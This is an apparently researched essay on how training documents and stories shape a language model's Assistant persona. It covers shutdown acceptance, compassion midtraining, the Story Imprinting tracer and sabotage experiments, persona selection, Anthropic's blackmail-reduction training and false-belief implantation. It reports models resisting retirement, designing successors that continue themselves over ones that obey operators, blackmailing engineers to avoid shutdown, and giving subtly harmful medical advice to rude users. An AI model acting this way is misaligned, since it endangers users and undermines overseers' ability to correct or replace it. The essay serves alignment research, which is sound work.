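After training, models that identified with their family resisted the retirement of the whole family more, but they resisted the other four changes less, by 17 to 35 points. Most self-descriptions also made a model more willing to accept its own shutdown if an identical copy would take over. A developer who wants a model to accept replacement might therefore do better to choose its self-description carefully than to leave it unspecified.

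The choices about successors are more worrying. In one scenario, the model had built a more capable successor and could decide how to set it up. In 96% of cases, models without added training chose a successor that follows its human operator. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences made that choice in only 41% to 46% of cases, and made the successor a continuation of themselves about as often.

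Hao and Ho argue that these tendencies can't come from the training dialogues, which contained no preferences. That is true only in a narrow sense, because the dialogues described when the model would "end," and people nearly always write about a person's end as something to avoid. A neutral definition may have been enough to connect the Assistant to thousands of characters who want to survive. If so, stories about people could affect a model's behavior without mentioning AI.

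All these results come from multiple-choice decisions in imaginary situations. None of the models could actually copy itself or refuse a shutdown. Each model also had only one training run per self-description. The results show that changing what a model says it is can change the choices it states, but they don't yet show that it changes what the model does.

Descriptions of people may also affect how models behave. *Social Priors* (2026) reports that training on descriptions of the people who use AI changed how much models trusted and cooperated. Text about misaligned AIs had a different pattern of effects.

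### Compassion in documents and in dialogues

Developers can teach a model a value through documents that describe it or dialogues that demonstrate it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) compared the two methods in *Alignment midtraining for animals* by training copies of Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on one or the other. They chose compassion for animals as the value because ordinary post-training rarely deals with it.

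The documents looked like institutional reports. They claimed that considering animals' welfare leads to better results and that helpful, honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for other creatures, but they never told the model to care about animals. In the dialogues, a user asked a question that an assistant could have answered callously, and the assistant answered with compassion. Another model then graded answers to 26 new questions, for example on whether they took the animals' interests into account.

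| Unrelated training examples afterwards | Score after documents | Score after dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

Training on documents had a large advantage over training on dialogues at first, but the advantage had disappeared after 5,000 ordinary examples. The dialogue-trained model's score rose over the same period, even though the new examples had nothing to do with animals. The test apparently measures, in part, how well a model answers questions of any kind, so we can't tell from the scores exactly how much compassion was left.

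The original advantage of documents over dialogue may also have come from giving the model 27 times as much text to learn from. The model learned from about 5.12 million tokens of documents but only 0.19 million tokens of dialogue, because the dialogue training counted only the assistant's short replies.

Two other comparisons concern the content of the documents. In one, Brazilek and Tidmarsh wrote documents promoting animal welfare, with and without the claim that AI assistants care about animals. Models scored higher when the documents included this claim, as we would expect if a model has to connect a lesson to the Assistant before the lesson can change the Assistant's answers. In the other, models trained on animal documents became more compassionate toward humans than models trained on documents about urban density, although the animal documents never mentioned humans. This difference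 remained after ordinary post-training.

Tice's effects lasted through post-training better than most of these did. Brazilek and Tidmarsh think the order of training may be responsible, because they added their documents to a model already trained as an assistant, whereas Tice's team started with base models. But they also started with a base model when they compared documents with and without AI, and training on ordinary examples still greatly reduced the scores. The amount of text may also matter, since Tice's main good-AI model got about a thousand times as much synthetic text.

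### A few contrary examples

The amount of later training may matter less than what it teaches. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading voyages to crews. A clerk can either follow a charter that shares work fairly among qualified crews or pick the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter.

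They then gave the model 8,192 example assignments in which both rules led to the same choice. When the rules later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. In another version, the team replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the clerk broke the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. That model followed the charter 13% of the time.

In that stage of training, only the 164 exceptions showed which rule to prefer. The other 98% of the examples fitted both rules equally well, so the exceptions did not have to outweigh them. Companies train models on vast numbers of tasks, and a few that happen to reward the wrong motive could have a similar effect.

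In conversation, the two models knew the charter about equally well and were about equally likely to say they preferred following rules to making a profit. But their choices differed by 77 points, which a developer who only asked about their values would have missed.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents could teach two parts of the charter that the later examples never used. GLM-4.5-Air complied with these parts 19% of the time without the documents and 53% of the time with them. A smaller model improved less, from 26% to 37%. When the team replaced demonstrations of these parts with general descriptions of clerks who follow them, the improvement shrank in both models. A story may therefore need to show a character making the choice, not just say that the character is fair.

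The setting was artificial, and most conditions had a single training run. Other methods may work better. The team cites research at Anthropic in which training on documents about the company's principles for its models improved their behavior in agent tests, and the improvement lasted after reward-based training.

The type of later training also mattered. In another model, Gemma 4, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points when that training used examples of assignments, but by only 8 when it used rewards and the model answered without reasoning first. When the model reasoned first, it often mentioned the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew.

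## Which characters a model takes after

Developers can write stories about good AIs for a model to learn from, but most characters in pretraining text are people. *Story Imprinting* (2026), from the research group Truthful AI, tests whether stories without AIs can change an Assistant, and which of their characters influence it most. Earlier work hinted that human characters matter. When Grosse and colleagues traced an Assistant's expressed desire not to be shut down to its training documents, one of the most influential was about a person struggling to survive in a desert.

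### How the experiments work

The researchers make each story in two steps. A language model first writes a conversation between two people, for example a student who wants comments on a draft and a friend who gives them. A second prompt asks for narration around the conversation, so the researchers can change what the narrator describes while keeping the dialogue exactly the same. Most of the stories are 500 to 1,000 words long, and they have hardly any plot.

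The team then fine-tunes a chat model on the stories, which means training it further on a small, specialized set of examples. In each example, a user asks for a story without mentioning the trait under study, and the Assistant replies with one. Most experiments use OpenAI's GPT-4.1 or Kimi-K2.6, an open model from Moonshot AI.

In most of the tests, one language model plays a user who chats with the Assistant over several turns about something like a barbecue or a bathroom floor, and another judges the transcripts. If fine-tuning had only taught the Assistant to write odd stories, it would behave normally in these chats.

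### Revenge for an insult

In the first experiment's stories, a knowledgeable person helps someone with an everyday task, such as planning a trip. In some, the person asking for help suddenly becomes insulting, and the helper stays calm and friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. The team trained GPT-4.1 on sets of 6,000 stories, with this sabotage in none, 100 or 2,000 of them.

The test chats covered 12 new situations. Most, such as adjusting an insulin dose, were more serious than those in the stories. After training with 100 sabotage stories, the Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of the chats where the user became rude and in none where the user was polite. Without sabotage stories, the rate with rude users was 0.9%. For Kimi-K2.6, the rate with rude users rose from 5.0% with no sabotage stories to 18.6% with 100 and 59.9% with 2,000.

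Some of these cases may not be sabotage. An Assistant that has warned a user not to bypass a circuit breaker might withdraw the warning just to placate the user when they get angry. The researchers therefore ran a stricter test in which the insult had nothing to do with the advice. In one scenario, the user mentions that naproxen, a painkiller, once gave them hives and wheezing. The user then insults the Assistant's writing and asks whether to take acetaminophen or ibuprofen for a headache. Ibuprofen is related to naproxen and could cause another serious reaction.

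After 2,000 sabotage stories, GPT-4.1 recommended the dangerous option to rude users in 8% to 64% of cases, depending on the scenario, and almost never to polite ones. After 100 stories, the rate was near zero even for rude users. The 16% in the first test may therefore partly reflect a greater tendency to back down, although the sabotage stories must have caused that too. Kimi-K2.6 chose the dangerous option in 3% to 22% of cases after 100 sabotage stories, so 100 can be enough in at least one model.

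### A preference nobody mentions

In the second experiment, only the narration conveyed the trait. A helper gives good advice on either spreadsheets or a personal crisis, such as losing a job, and never states a preference. In one set of 4,000 stories, the helper's body language suggests enjoyment of spreadsheets and discomfort with emotional support. For example, the helper's fingers settle on the grid of cells like a pianist's on the keys. A second set reverses these reactions, and a third describes neutral actions. Two language models checked the narration, and the researchers discarded any story in which either found a stated preference.

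They then asked Kimi-K2.6 which of two tasks it would rather do. The table shows how likely it was to choose the first kind of task in each pair. The second pair did not appear in the stories.

| Stories used in training | Spreadsheets over emotional support | Logic puzzles over comforting books and films |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral | 43% | 36% |
| Helper seems to like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
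| Helper seems to dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

In a similar experiment with Latin and botany, the rate of choosing Latin rose from 36% to 81% when the helpers seemed to like Latin, and fell to 22% when they seemed to like botany. GPT-4.1 also responded to both sets of stories. However, neutral stories alone made it much less likely to choose spreadsheets, so its low rate after the "dislike" stories (19%, compared with 24% before training) can't be attributed to the helpers' body language.

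The Assistant may not have taken the preference from the character. The narration also puts words like "tightened" and "pale" near spreadsheets, so the model may have learned to associate spreadsheets with unpleasant words. Researchers could check this by giving the same body language to the person asking for help. If the Assistant still came to avoid spreadsheets, it would not matter much whose discomfort the story described. The existing test also measures only the Assistant's stated choice, given as a single letter, not how willingly or well it works on a spreadsheet.

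*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) provides related evidence that is a little closer to conduct, from models trained on reactions that imply a positive or negative belief about oneself. Models whose training implied a low opinion of their own competence answered "I don't know" more often than those whose training implied a high one, by 7 to 16 percentage points in five training runs. But the reactions were in the first person, so the models did not have to take anything from a character in somebody else's story.

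### Bees, crows and the affinity effect

These experiments show that an Assistant can pick up traits from human characters, but they don't show which characters. Asking the Assistant would not help much. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' predictions of their own behavior fit other models' behavior nearly as well as their own, and that models understate harmful behavior when the question is about themselves.

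The researchers instead used tracers, which are harmless, unusual behaviors given to one type of character in training stories so that researchers can recognize the source if the model adopts them. In half of the experiment's stories, one person forbids another to do something, and the person given the order keeps bringing up an animal from then on. In one story, a woman tells a colleague not to use a contaminated dataset. He agrees, and then works facts about crows into his advice on the shelf life of lemon-tahini bowls.

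Each training set had 4,000 stories about a helpful, polite character and 4,000 about a rival character, such as a dismissive one who wants to get out of the conversation. The helpful character might talk about bees and the dismissive one about crows. The researchers then trained another model with the animals swapped. If a model picked up bee facts 40% of the time and crow facts 20% of the time, regardless of who said them, the helpful character would seem twice as influential as the dismissive one in the first training set and half as influential in the second. Averaging the two results would give 30% for each character.

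On average, Kimi-K2.6's Assistant adopted the helpful character's animal more often than the rival's in all five comparisons. It adopted the helpful character's animal in about 50% of chats and the dismissive character's in about 10%. The gap was smallest when the rival was just as polite but asked for help instead of giving it, at about 30% against 20%. The other three rivals were a sarcastic helper, a peer who both asks and answers questions, and a saboteur who sounds like an expert but gives harmful advice. The team calls this pattern the affinity effect, meaning that a model's Assistant adopts more from story characters that resemble it. They found it again with different tracers (talking like a pirate or in Shakespearean English) and, at lower rates, in GPT-4.1.

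In a smaller test, the researchers paired the unhelpful or unpleasant characters with one another. The saboteur and the sarcastic helper generally influenced the Assistant more than the dismissive character did. Each combination had only one training run, but the result suggests that a helpful manner can make a character influential even when its help is bad. If so, an adviser like Iago, whom everyone in *Othello* trusts, might affect an Assistant more than an openly hostile character would.

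The characters differed in more than helpfulness, though. A dismissive character gives short, evasive replies, so stories about one look less like a normal chat with an Assistant. The model may have responded to how much the story resembled a normal chat rather than how much the character resembled the Assistant. The evidence that resemblance matters in people is also mixed, as the experiments on children and human characters showed.

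### Changing who the Assistant is

If resemblance matters, changing the Assistant's manner should change which character's tracer animal appears. The researchers tested this without further training by adding a system prompt, a set of instructions given to the model before the conversation. When the prompt told the model to be dismissive, it mostly brought up the dismissive character's animal. A sarcastic prompt likewise brought up the sarcastic character's animal. Prompts for the saboteur and the peer had weaker effects, mostly reducing mentions of the helpful character's animal.

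The model must therefore have learned both tracers, even though the default Assistant mainly used one. A developer who checked only the default Assistant could miss a behavior that the model had learned for a different type of character.

Another experiment made the Assistant resemble the rival in steps. The rival was again helpful, but it was sarcastic, used numbered lists and ended every reply with a sentence in French. As system prompts gave the Assistant more of these features, the rival's animal generally became more common and the regular helper's less common. With two features, the rival's animal was already the more common one, whether the researchers started with sarcasm or with French. Both characters gave useful advice, so general helpfulness is unlikely to explain everything.

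The effect also appears in a base model, before post-training has formed an Assistant. The team trained DeepSeek-V3.1 Base directly on the stories, then gave it sample dialogues with either a helpful AI or an irritable friend called Fred. The helpful AI adopted more from helpful characters, and Fred adopted more from dismissive and sarcastic ones. But Fred still adopted more from the helpful character than from the peer or the person asking for help.

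### Sweatshirts from Yale

It is hard to write a sarcastic character who is identical to a polite one in every other respect. The researchers came closer to changing only one trait when they varied the name of a university. They wrote stories with a blank for the name, then filled in either an elite university, such as Yale or Cambridge, or a less prestigious one, such as Wichita State or Middle Tennessee State. The name appeared about five times per story, on items such as sweatshirts and mugs, and had nothing to do with the conversation. When the other person said they were confused, the helper began referring to otters or octopuses.

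GPT-4.1 adopted the elite-university helpers' animal in 49.6% of chats and the other helpers' animal in 21.7%. The elite group's animal was also more common in all six versions of the experiment that varied the animals, the trigger and the amount of narration, but the gap ranged from 3 to 28 percentage points.

For Kimi-K2.6, the result depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. At a low rate, the figures were 44.7% and 13.0%. At a rate five times higher, they were 26.5% and 23.3%, with no clear difference between them. The experiments with helpful and dismissive characters used the higher rate, so the university effect is evidently more fragile than the effect in those experiments.

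The team concludes that the model represents the Assistant as similar to people from elite universities. ChatGPT, for example, often answers "MIT" when asked where it would have gone to university. The Assistant may resemble these people because it is a technical expert on many subjects, or because treating it as one of them improved its answers during post-training. The team doubts that the model simply trusts prestigious sources, because Slocum et al. (2025) found that source credibility had little effect on what models came to believe.

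Familiarity is another possible explanation. Harvard and Oxford probably appear in pretraining text far more often than Wichita State, and a model might learn new associations more easily for common names. Comparing famous universities of low prestige with obscure ones of high prestige would help separate the two explanations.

### When balanced stories change the answer

The university method can also test values. In another set of 6,000 stories, half have a character who argues that protecting future generations should be a high moral priority, and half have one who argues that people alive today should come first. In one version, the characters from elite universities argue for future generations and the others argue for people alive today. A second version reverses this, and a third assigns universities at random.

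The researchers then asked GPT-4.1 open questions about moral priorities. They also asked it to choose between pairs of invented charities, such as one that monitors new pathogens and one that distributes malaria nets.

| Stories used in training | Open answers that favored the future | Probability of choosing the future-focused charity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 16.3% |
| Universities assigned at random | 27.5% | 69.2% |
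| Elite characters defend the future | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| Elite characters defend the present | 21.1% | 44.8% |

The affiliations affected both measures, but the largest change in the table, from 16.3% to 69.2%, came from stories that gave equal space to both positions and connected neither with prestige. If the researchers had compared their models only with the original GPT-4.1, they might have attributed a 55-point rise to elite characters, although the random version accounts for 53 of those points. They might even have concluded that elite characters who defend the present make a model favor the future.

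It isn't clear why balanced stories had this effect. Perhaps the original model already favored charities with proven results, so arguments for the future were less predictable to it and it learned more from them. That could explain a move toward 50%, but not a move beyond it.

The open answers also changed more than the table suggests. The original model often gave mixed answers, while the trained models nearly always favored either the present or the future. The share favoring the future hardly rose after training on the random version, so the share favoring the present must have grown. The same stories therefore seem to have moved the model's stated views toward the present but its charity choices toward the future.

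In Kimi-K2.6, the random version raised the future-focused share of open answers from 23.3% to 61.3%. The share rose to 84.2% when elite characters defended the future, but was 61.8% when they defended the present, about the same as with the random version. We therefore can't conclude that prestige helps every position equally.

### Patterns of words or patterns of character

Word association probably explains part of the tracers' success, since the trigger and the animals are easy to recognize from words alone. If "crow" often follows "don't" in the training text, a model may mention crows after any prohibition without having learned anything about characters.

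Word patterns alone don't explain why the same prohibition brings out bees in a polite Assistant and crows in a dismissive one. A word pattern could still be involved if polite and dismissive characters use different vocabulary, but it would have to depend on the whole conversation so far. The sabotage experiment is also hard to explain this way, because harmful advice about insulin shares few words with harmful advice about planning a trip.

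The researchers also tried putting the prohibition in the user's first message, although it never came that early in the stories. The Assistant still favored the more helpful character's animal, but it mentioned either animal less often than in longer chats. It hardly ever mentioned either one without a prohibition.

The team proposes that, just after an insult or a prohibition, the model internally represents the situation, including who is speaking and how they have behaved. If its representation during a chat is similar enough to the one during a story, the model continues in the same way. Experiments have to determine which similarities count. A conversation between people in a kitchen differs from a chat with an AI in many ways, but these differences evidently matter less than whether the speaker has been helpful.

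This account fits the results, but it would explain almost any result unless researchers can measure the similarity separately. One possible measure is a character's position along the direction inside a model that *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes. According to Marks and colleagues, the Assistant lies at one end of this direction, close to helpful, professional human roles, and the same direction exists in models before post-training. The account would be much stronger if a character's position predicted how much the Assistant adopted from that character in stories the researchers hadn't used before.

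### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues have a more specific theory of how training changes the Assistant, which they call the persona selection model. They call the characters that a model learns to simulate in pretraining personas. The model also learns implicitly how likely each persona is to be the Assistant. Post-training then supplies evidence. If the Assistant gives answer *y* to request *x* in a training example, personas that would give that answer become more likely:

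P(persona | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*y* | *x*, persona) × P(persona)

Suppose there are only two candidates, a careful programmer with a probability of 98% and a malicious one with 2%. The careful programmer would put a security hole in code one time in a hundred, and the malicious one half the time. After one training example with such a hole, the malicious programmer's probability rises to about 51%, and after a second it reaches 98%. If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a class on security, both programmers would have written it and the probabilities would have stayed the same.

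This explains some strange results. Models trained to write insecure code that users hadn't asked for have expressed a wish to harm people, but the effect goes away when the users in the training data ask for insecure code. A model trained to use archaic names for birds said that the United States had 38 states, as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Marks and colleagues also point to Assistants that refer to "our ancestors" when they explain why people crave sugar.

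Some evidence also supports the claim about pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examined 17 stages in the pretraining of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It looked for directions in the model's internal activity that researchers can strengthen to make the model show a trait such as evil. These directions appeared early in pretraining and remained stable.

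A model can adopt traits from human characters without contradicting the theory, because people are among the personas. The problem is that a character's traits aren't evidence of the writer's. A good writer can write about a man who talks about crows whenever somebody forbids him something, and we learn nothing about how the writer reacts to being forbidden something. By the theory's own reasoning, an Assistant that writes such a story on request has shown only that it writes stories. Hao and Ho, by contrast, used dialogues to tell each model what it was, and in 72 of 75 comparisons the model then favored or protected that thing more than before.

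The tracers are also hard to reconcile with the theory that post-training selects a persona from pretraining text. That text probably contains no persona that is helpful until it hears "don't" and then talks constantly about bees, so post-training can't have selected one. The researchers say their results complicate the theory.

The theory could survive with a change. Marks and colleagues accept that a model can learn about its personas from statements as well as demonstrations. In one experiment they cite, a model was trained on the statement that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German, and it answered in German when told to act as Pangolin. Thousands of stories might similarly teach a model that helpful people talk about bees when told not to do something. The Assistant would then do the same because it is that kind of helpful person. On this view, the stories change what the personas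 are like and may also change which one the model selects.

Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about good AIs to the training data, but in preliminary experiments for *Story Imprinting*, stories about AIs did not influence the Assistant significantly more than stories about people. This seems to conflict with Brazilek and Tidmarsh's finding that mentioning AI assistants helped. Their documents without AI may have lacked any character similar to an Assistant, while the stories in *Story Imprinting* already had one in their helpful people. If that explains the difference, a story about an honest navigator might teach an Assistant nearly as much as one about an honest ship's computer, as long as the navigator talks and behaves like an Assistant.

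### From small experiments to real training

The stories in these experiments made up a large share of the models' final training data, unlike any group of stories in real training. Some simple triggered behaviors survived when the researchers mixed the stories with ordinary chat examples, but the affinity experiments on the base model gave much weaker results when they mixed the stories with text resembling pretraining data. The researchers did not test whether the traits would survive a company's full post-training.

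Nearly all the evidence also comes from just two chat models and one base model. The two chat models don't always react alike, since they differed after neutral stories. In rare cases, a fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 replied with fiction instead of an answer, and the researchers left those replies out of the rates for the bee and crow experiments.

How far a trait spreads may follow a rule. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) trained models to answer questions in one domain, such as medicine, as a particular persona. It then measured how often the persona appeared in that domain and in others, such as cooking. The two rates often fell on a straight line when converted to positions on a bell curve, where 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. For example, if the cooking rate were always one unit below the medical rate, a persona that appeared in 84% of medical answers would appear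 in 50% of cooking answers, and one that appeared in 50% would appear in 16%. Those models learned from answers written in the persona's voice, so the rule may not apply to traits that come from stories.

Unlike most fiction, each story in the experiments is a single conversation in which the character's trait has no consequences and nobody learns anything. A novel may show a kind doctor lying to a patient, regretting it and losing the patient's trust. The experiments suggest that an Assistant might take after the doctor, but they can't show whether it would learn to lie, to regret lying or to avoid lying.

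## Whether reasons, inner life, credibility and surprise strengthen a story's effect on a model

A writer can tell the same events in many ways. When a ship's computer reports its own error, the narrator may describe only the report or also describe the computer's thoughts at length. The account may appear in a respected journal or an anonymous post, and its outcome may be obvious or surprising. Developers have begun to test whether such choices change what a model learns, though most of their experiments used conversations, essays or false facts rather than stories.

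### Reasons for a good choice

In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company then tried to train this behavior out of Claude. First, the researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar scenarios, each offering an unethical way to reach a goal, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant didn't take it. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these transcripts lowered its misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. The rate is an average over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime.

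For a second set of examples, the researchers gave Claude extra instructions before it answered. In the best version, they told it to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training so that the model would learn to answer this way without them. The assistant behaved well in both sets, but it discussed its ethical reasons more in the second. Training on the second set lowered the misalignment rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much text.

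The researchers conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. But the first set also contained reasons. In one of its transcripts, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats considers sabotaging a rival system but refuses because it decides that safety comes before speed. The extra instructions also named particular values, such as openness and deference to people. The second set may therefore have worked better because the assistant showed better judgment, not because it explained itself at greater length.

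In a third set, the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI. In one conversation, a security engineer for a power grid asks how far automated defenses should act without human approval. Claude discusses the risks but says the people responsible for the grid should set the limit. Three million tokens of such advice reduced misalignment as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios that closely resembled the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct.

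Most of this effect depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how the company wants Claude to think and behave. Without the rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The rewriting could change an answer's reasons, tone and recommendations at once, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the reasons either.

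Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, controlled the examples more tightly. They trained two copies of a small base model, Llama 3.1-8B, on documents explaining why an AI might prefer some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. In the first copy's documents, the reason was that the AI favored affordable things, and in the second's, that it favored American things. They then trained both copies on identical chats in which an assistant stated the cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first tended to choose cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

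The chats were the same, so the difference must have come from the documents. If stories work the same way, a story's stated motive could determine what a model learns from later examples. Suppose the ferryman returns the purse in one story because it isn't his, and in another because he is afraid of the merchant. A model then trained on many examples of people returning lost property might learn honesty after the first story and caution after the second.

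Li and colleagues also compared reasons with more detailed rules. They wrote three guides to an AI's conduct, all with the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added explanations of the values behind them, and the third added many subrules instead. The second and third guides were equally long, and the models trained on the same amount of text about each guide. Explanations and subrules both reduced misalignment compared with the bare rules.

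Explanations more clearly reduced one kind of failure, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify doing harm. In the model Qwen2.5, the rate of this failure was 20% with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In the newer Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. Explanations therefore seem to help a model apply a rule as its writer intended, but part of their benefit may come from giving the model more information.

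The documents were also much less effective without later examples. Training on documents about self-preservation, then on chats demonstrating good conduct, lowered the misalignment rate in the shutdown tests from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5 and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3. Li and colleagues found that neither the documents nor the chats alone lowered it nearly as much. However, with as many as 80,000 chats that included the assistant's reasoning, Qwen3 did almost as well without the documents. A model may not need to learn the reasons from a story if later training demonstrates them often enough.

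### Stories that narrate a character's thoughts

At the time of the shutdown tests, nearly all of Claude's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, in which it had no tools and could not act on its own. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude therefore treated the tests as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories usually do. Their evidence comes from a test about sabotaging cancer research, in which they gave the AI several randomly chosen names. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often under these names than under the name Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude. Safety training had apparently changed how the model played Claude more than how it played AIs in general.

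The researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of plainly fictional stories about AIs that follow the constitution, to change the model's predictions about other AIs. The stories did not target blackmail or the other tests. After some general chat training, the model misbehaved significantly less than one not trained on the stories. Training on a much larger collection of documents about the constitution and many positive stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

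The researchers then tested stories in which the narrator describes an AI's inner life, including its thoughts and how it deals with its emotions. They generated about 12,000 of these stories, or roughly 30 million tokens. The AI sets boundaries, manages self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations. Many of the plots are just such conversations with users. Adding these stories to the earlier documents reduced blackmail and other misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. A rate of 30%, for example, would fall to between 10% and 23%.

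The narration may not have caused this improvement. The stories also added text, and in the researchers' other experiments, blackmail became rarer as they added more text. They did not train a model on stories with the same events but no thoughts or feelings. Kutasov and colleagues say they are uncertain which features such stories need, and that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

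In the *Story Imprinting* experiments, descriptions of body language alone changed how much a model said it liked spreadsheets, which is some evidence that narration matters. But a liking for spreadsheets is much simpler than emotional balance, so the result may not carry over.

A model can also learn about a character without applying the lesson to itself. After training on the constitution, Anthropic's models gave different answers when researchers asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think." The difference remained when later training included excellent answers about Claude's values, and it persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers take this as a sign that the models do not fully identify with Claude. If so, a model may take even a story that names the Assistant to be about somebody else.

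Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on imitation blog posts, emails and discussion threads in which Gemini shows desirable traits. The first models could list the traits when asked for important values, but did not reliably show them in conversation. Better documents later improved results on most, but not all, of the tests of conduct. In Anthropic's experiments, by contrast, models with better knowledge of the constitution also tended to blackmail less. Knowledge of the desired values may be necessary for good conduct but not always sufficient.

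The Gemini team suspected that part of the trouble came from a plot used in many of their early documents, in which a character criticized Gemini for some action and then suddenly realized that Gemini had been right. People often enjoy a story about a skeptic who changes sides, but a model that learns to predict the whole story must also learn to predict the criticism. The team told the models that wrote the documents to avoid this plot. They also asked for each document to make clear what trait Gemini showed, how it acted on that trait and why. They made several changes at once and didn't test them separately, so we don't know whether the plot did any harm.

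### Why Anthropic and OpenAI got different results

OpenAI's experiment with documents about good and bad AIs found much weaker effects than Anthropic's, with little difference on most chat and agent tests. OpenAI's documents also gave reasons why the AI avoided the alternative, so a lack of reasons doesn't explain the weaker effects. The documents differed from Anthropic's in many other ways.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
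|---|---|---|
| Form of the documents | Discussions of the constitution in many formats, plus fiction | Articles, lectures, textbook chapters and fiction, each about an AI choosing between two actions |
| AIs described | Claude and fictional AIs | Fictional AIs |
| Amount of text | More than 300 million tokens in the large collections | About 340 million tokens |
| Later training | General chats, and in one experiment rewards for harmless conduct | Examples and rewards for math, coding and answering questions |
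| Model | Versions of Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku | A model similar to o4-mini |
| Main tests | Blackmail, sabotage, framing someone for a crime | Multiple-choice questions, varied chat tests and agent tests |

The amount of text can't explain the gap, since OpenAI used as much as Anthropic did. Later training is a more likely explanation. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, and Li and colleagues found that documents worked far better when later examples demonstrated the same values. However, Anthropic's model in the 65% to 19% comparison was trained only on general chats after its documents, so documents can have a large effect without special ethical examples.

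The companies also tested different kinds of durability. Anthropic ran reward-based training on several versions of a Haiku model, and the versions that had read about the constitution kept their advantage throughout. But that training rewarded harmless conduct, which the documents also encouraged. OpenAI's training rewarded correct answers and did not particularly encourage the model to keep the values it had read about. Anthropic's result shows that what a model learns from the documents can last through training that supports it, which is a less demanding test than millions of coding tasks. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating.

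The two sets of results disagree less when we compare similar tests. In OpenAI's version of the same blackmail scenario, the model trained on good documents behaved substantially better than the one trained without documents. Blackmail was also the only chat test on which reward-based training did not improve the models' conduct. Anthropic's main tests may measure behavior that documents influence easily.

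Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic also didn't compare its model with one trained on documents about bad AIs. It only compared training with its documents to training without them, so some of the improvement could come from greater alertness to misconduct, which OpenAI suspects in its own models. Nobody has tested both companies' documents on the same model with the same later training, so we can't say which of these differences matters most.

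### Respected sources and warning labels

People often give more weight to a story from someone they respect. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models do the same when they learn false facts. One false fact was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F. For each fact, they trained a model on 40,000 synthetic documents in which it was true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Most experiments used Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters.

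The researchers tested whether the model would use and defend the false fact as well as repeat it. For instance, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They also had another model argue against the false fact over several turns. For most false facts that did not contradict basic science or history, the trained model used and defended the false information.

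They then rewrote the documents to change how credible the sources looked. One version used only real, well-known people and institutions, another used invented but believable ones, and a third named no authorities. The three versions worked equally well. Replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened the belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, and one of those tests used highly technical passages. Clear statements of the false fact and consistency between documents mattered much more than realism.

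This seems to conflict with earlier research cited by Slocum and colleagues, which suggests that models can learn to trust sources that look reliable. A model may need to see a source proved right repeatedly before the source's name has any effect. The result also concerns facts, so a model might still adopt the habits of a character from an elite university, even if the character's credentials don't make it more likely to accept their factual claims.

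Warning labels had surprisingly little effect. The researchers began every document with a sentence stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, they listed exactly which claims were false. These labels weakened belief only in the most absurd claims, such as a law under which gravity falls with the cube of distance. The model could easily identify the documents as unreliable when asked, but it did not use this ability to reject false claims during training.

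One kind of label did work. Some training conversations included a statement that the facts were false and an instruction to pretend they were true. When the researchers later removed the instruction, the model no longer expressed the false belief. They suggest that it had learned the material as part of a role, separate from what it would say in its ordinary character.

A publisher's note that a story is fiction may therefore do little to stop a model from learning from it. Anthropic's stories were obviously fictional and still changed models' behavior. An instruction to pretend might do more, but this is uncertain. The models in the *Story Imprinting* experiments trained on writing stories at a user's request, which is also a kind of pretending, and they still took on traits from the characters. Perhaps pretending protects a model only if the model knows that it is contradicting its own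 beliefs.

### Surprising words and where they spread

A text is surprising to a language model if it contains words to which the model assigns low probability. Such words incur a larger penalty in training and so change the model's parameters more, but the change may also affect answers unrelated to the text.

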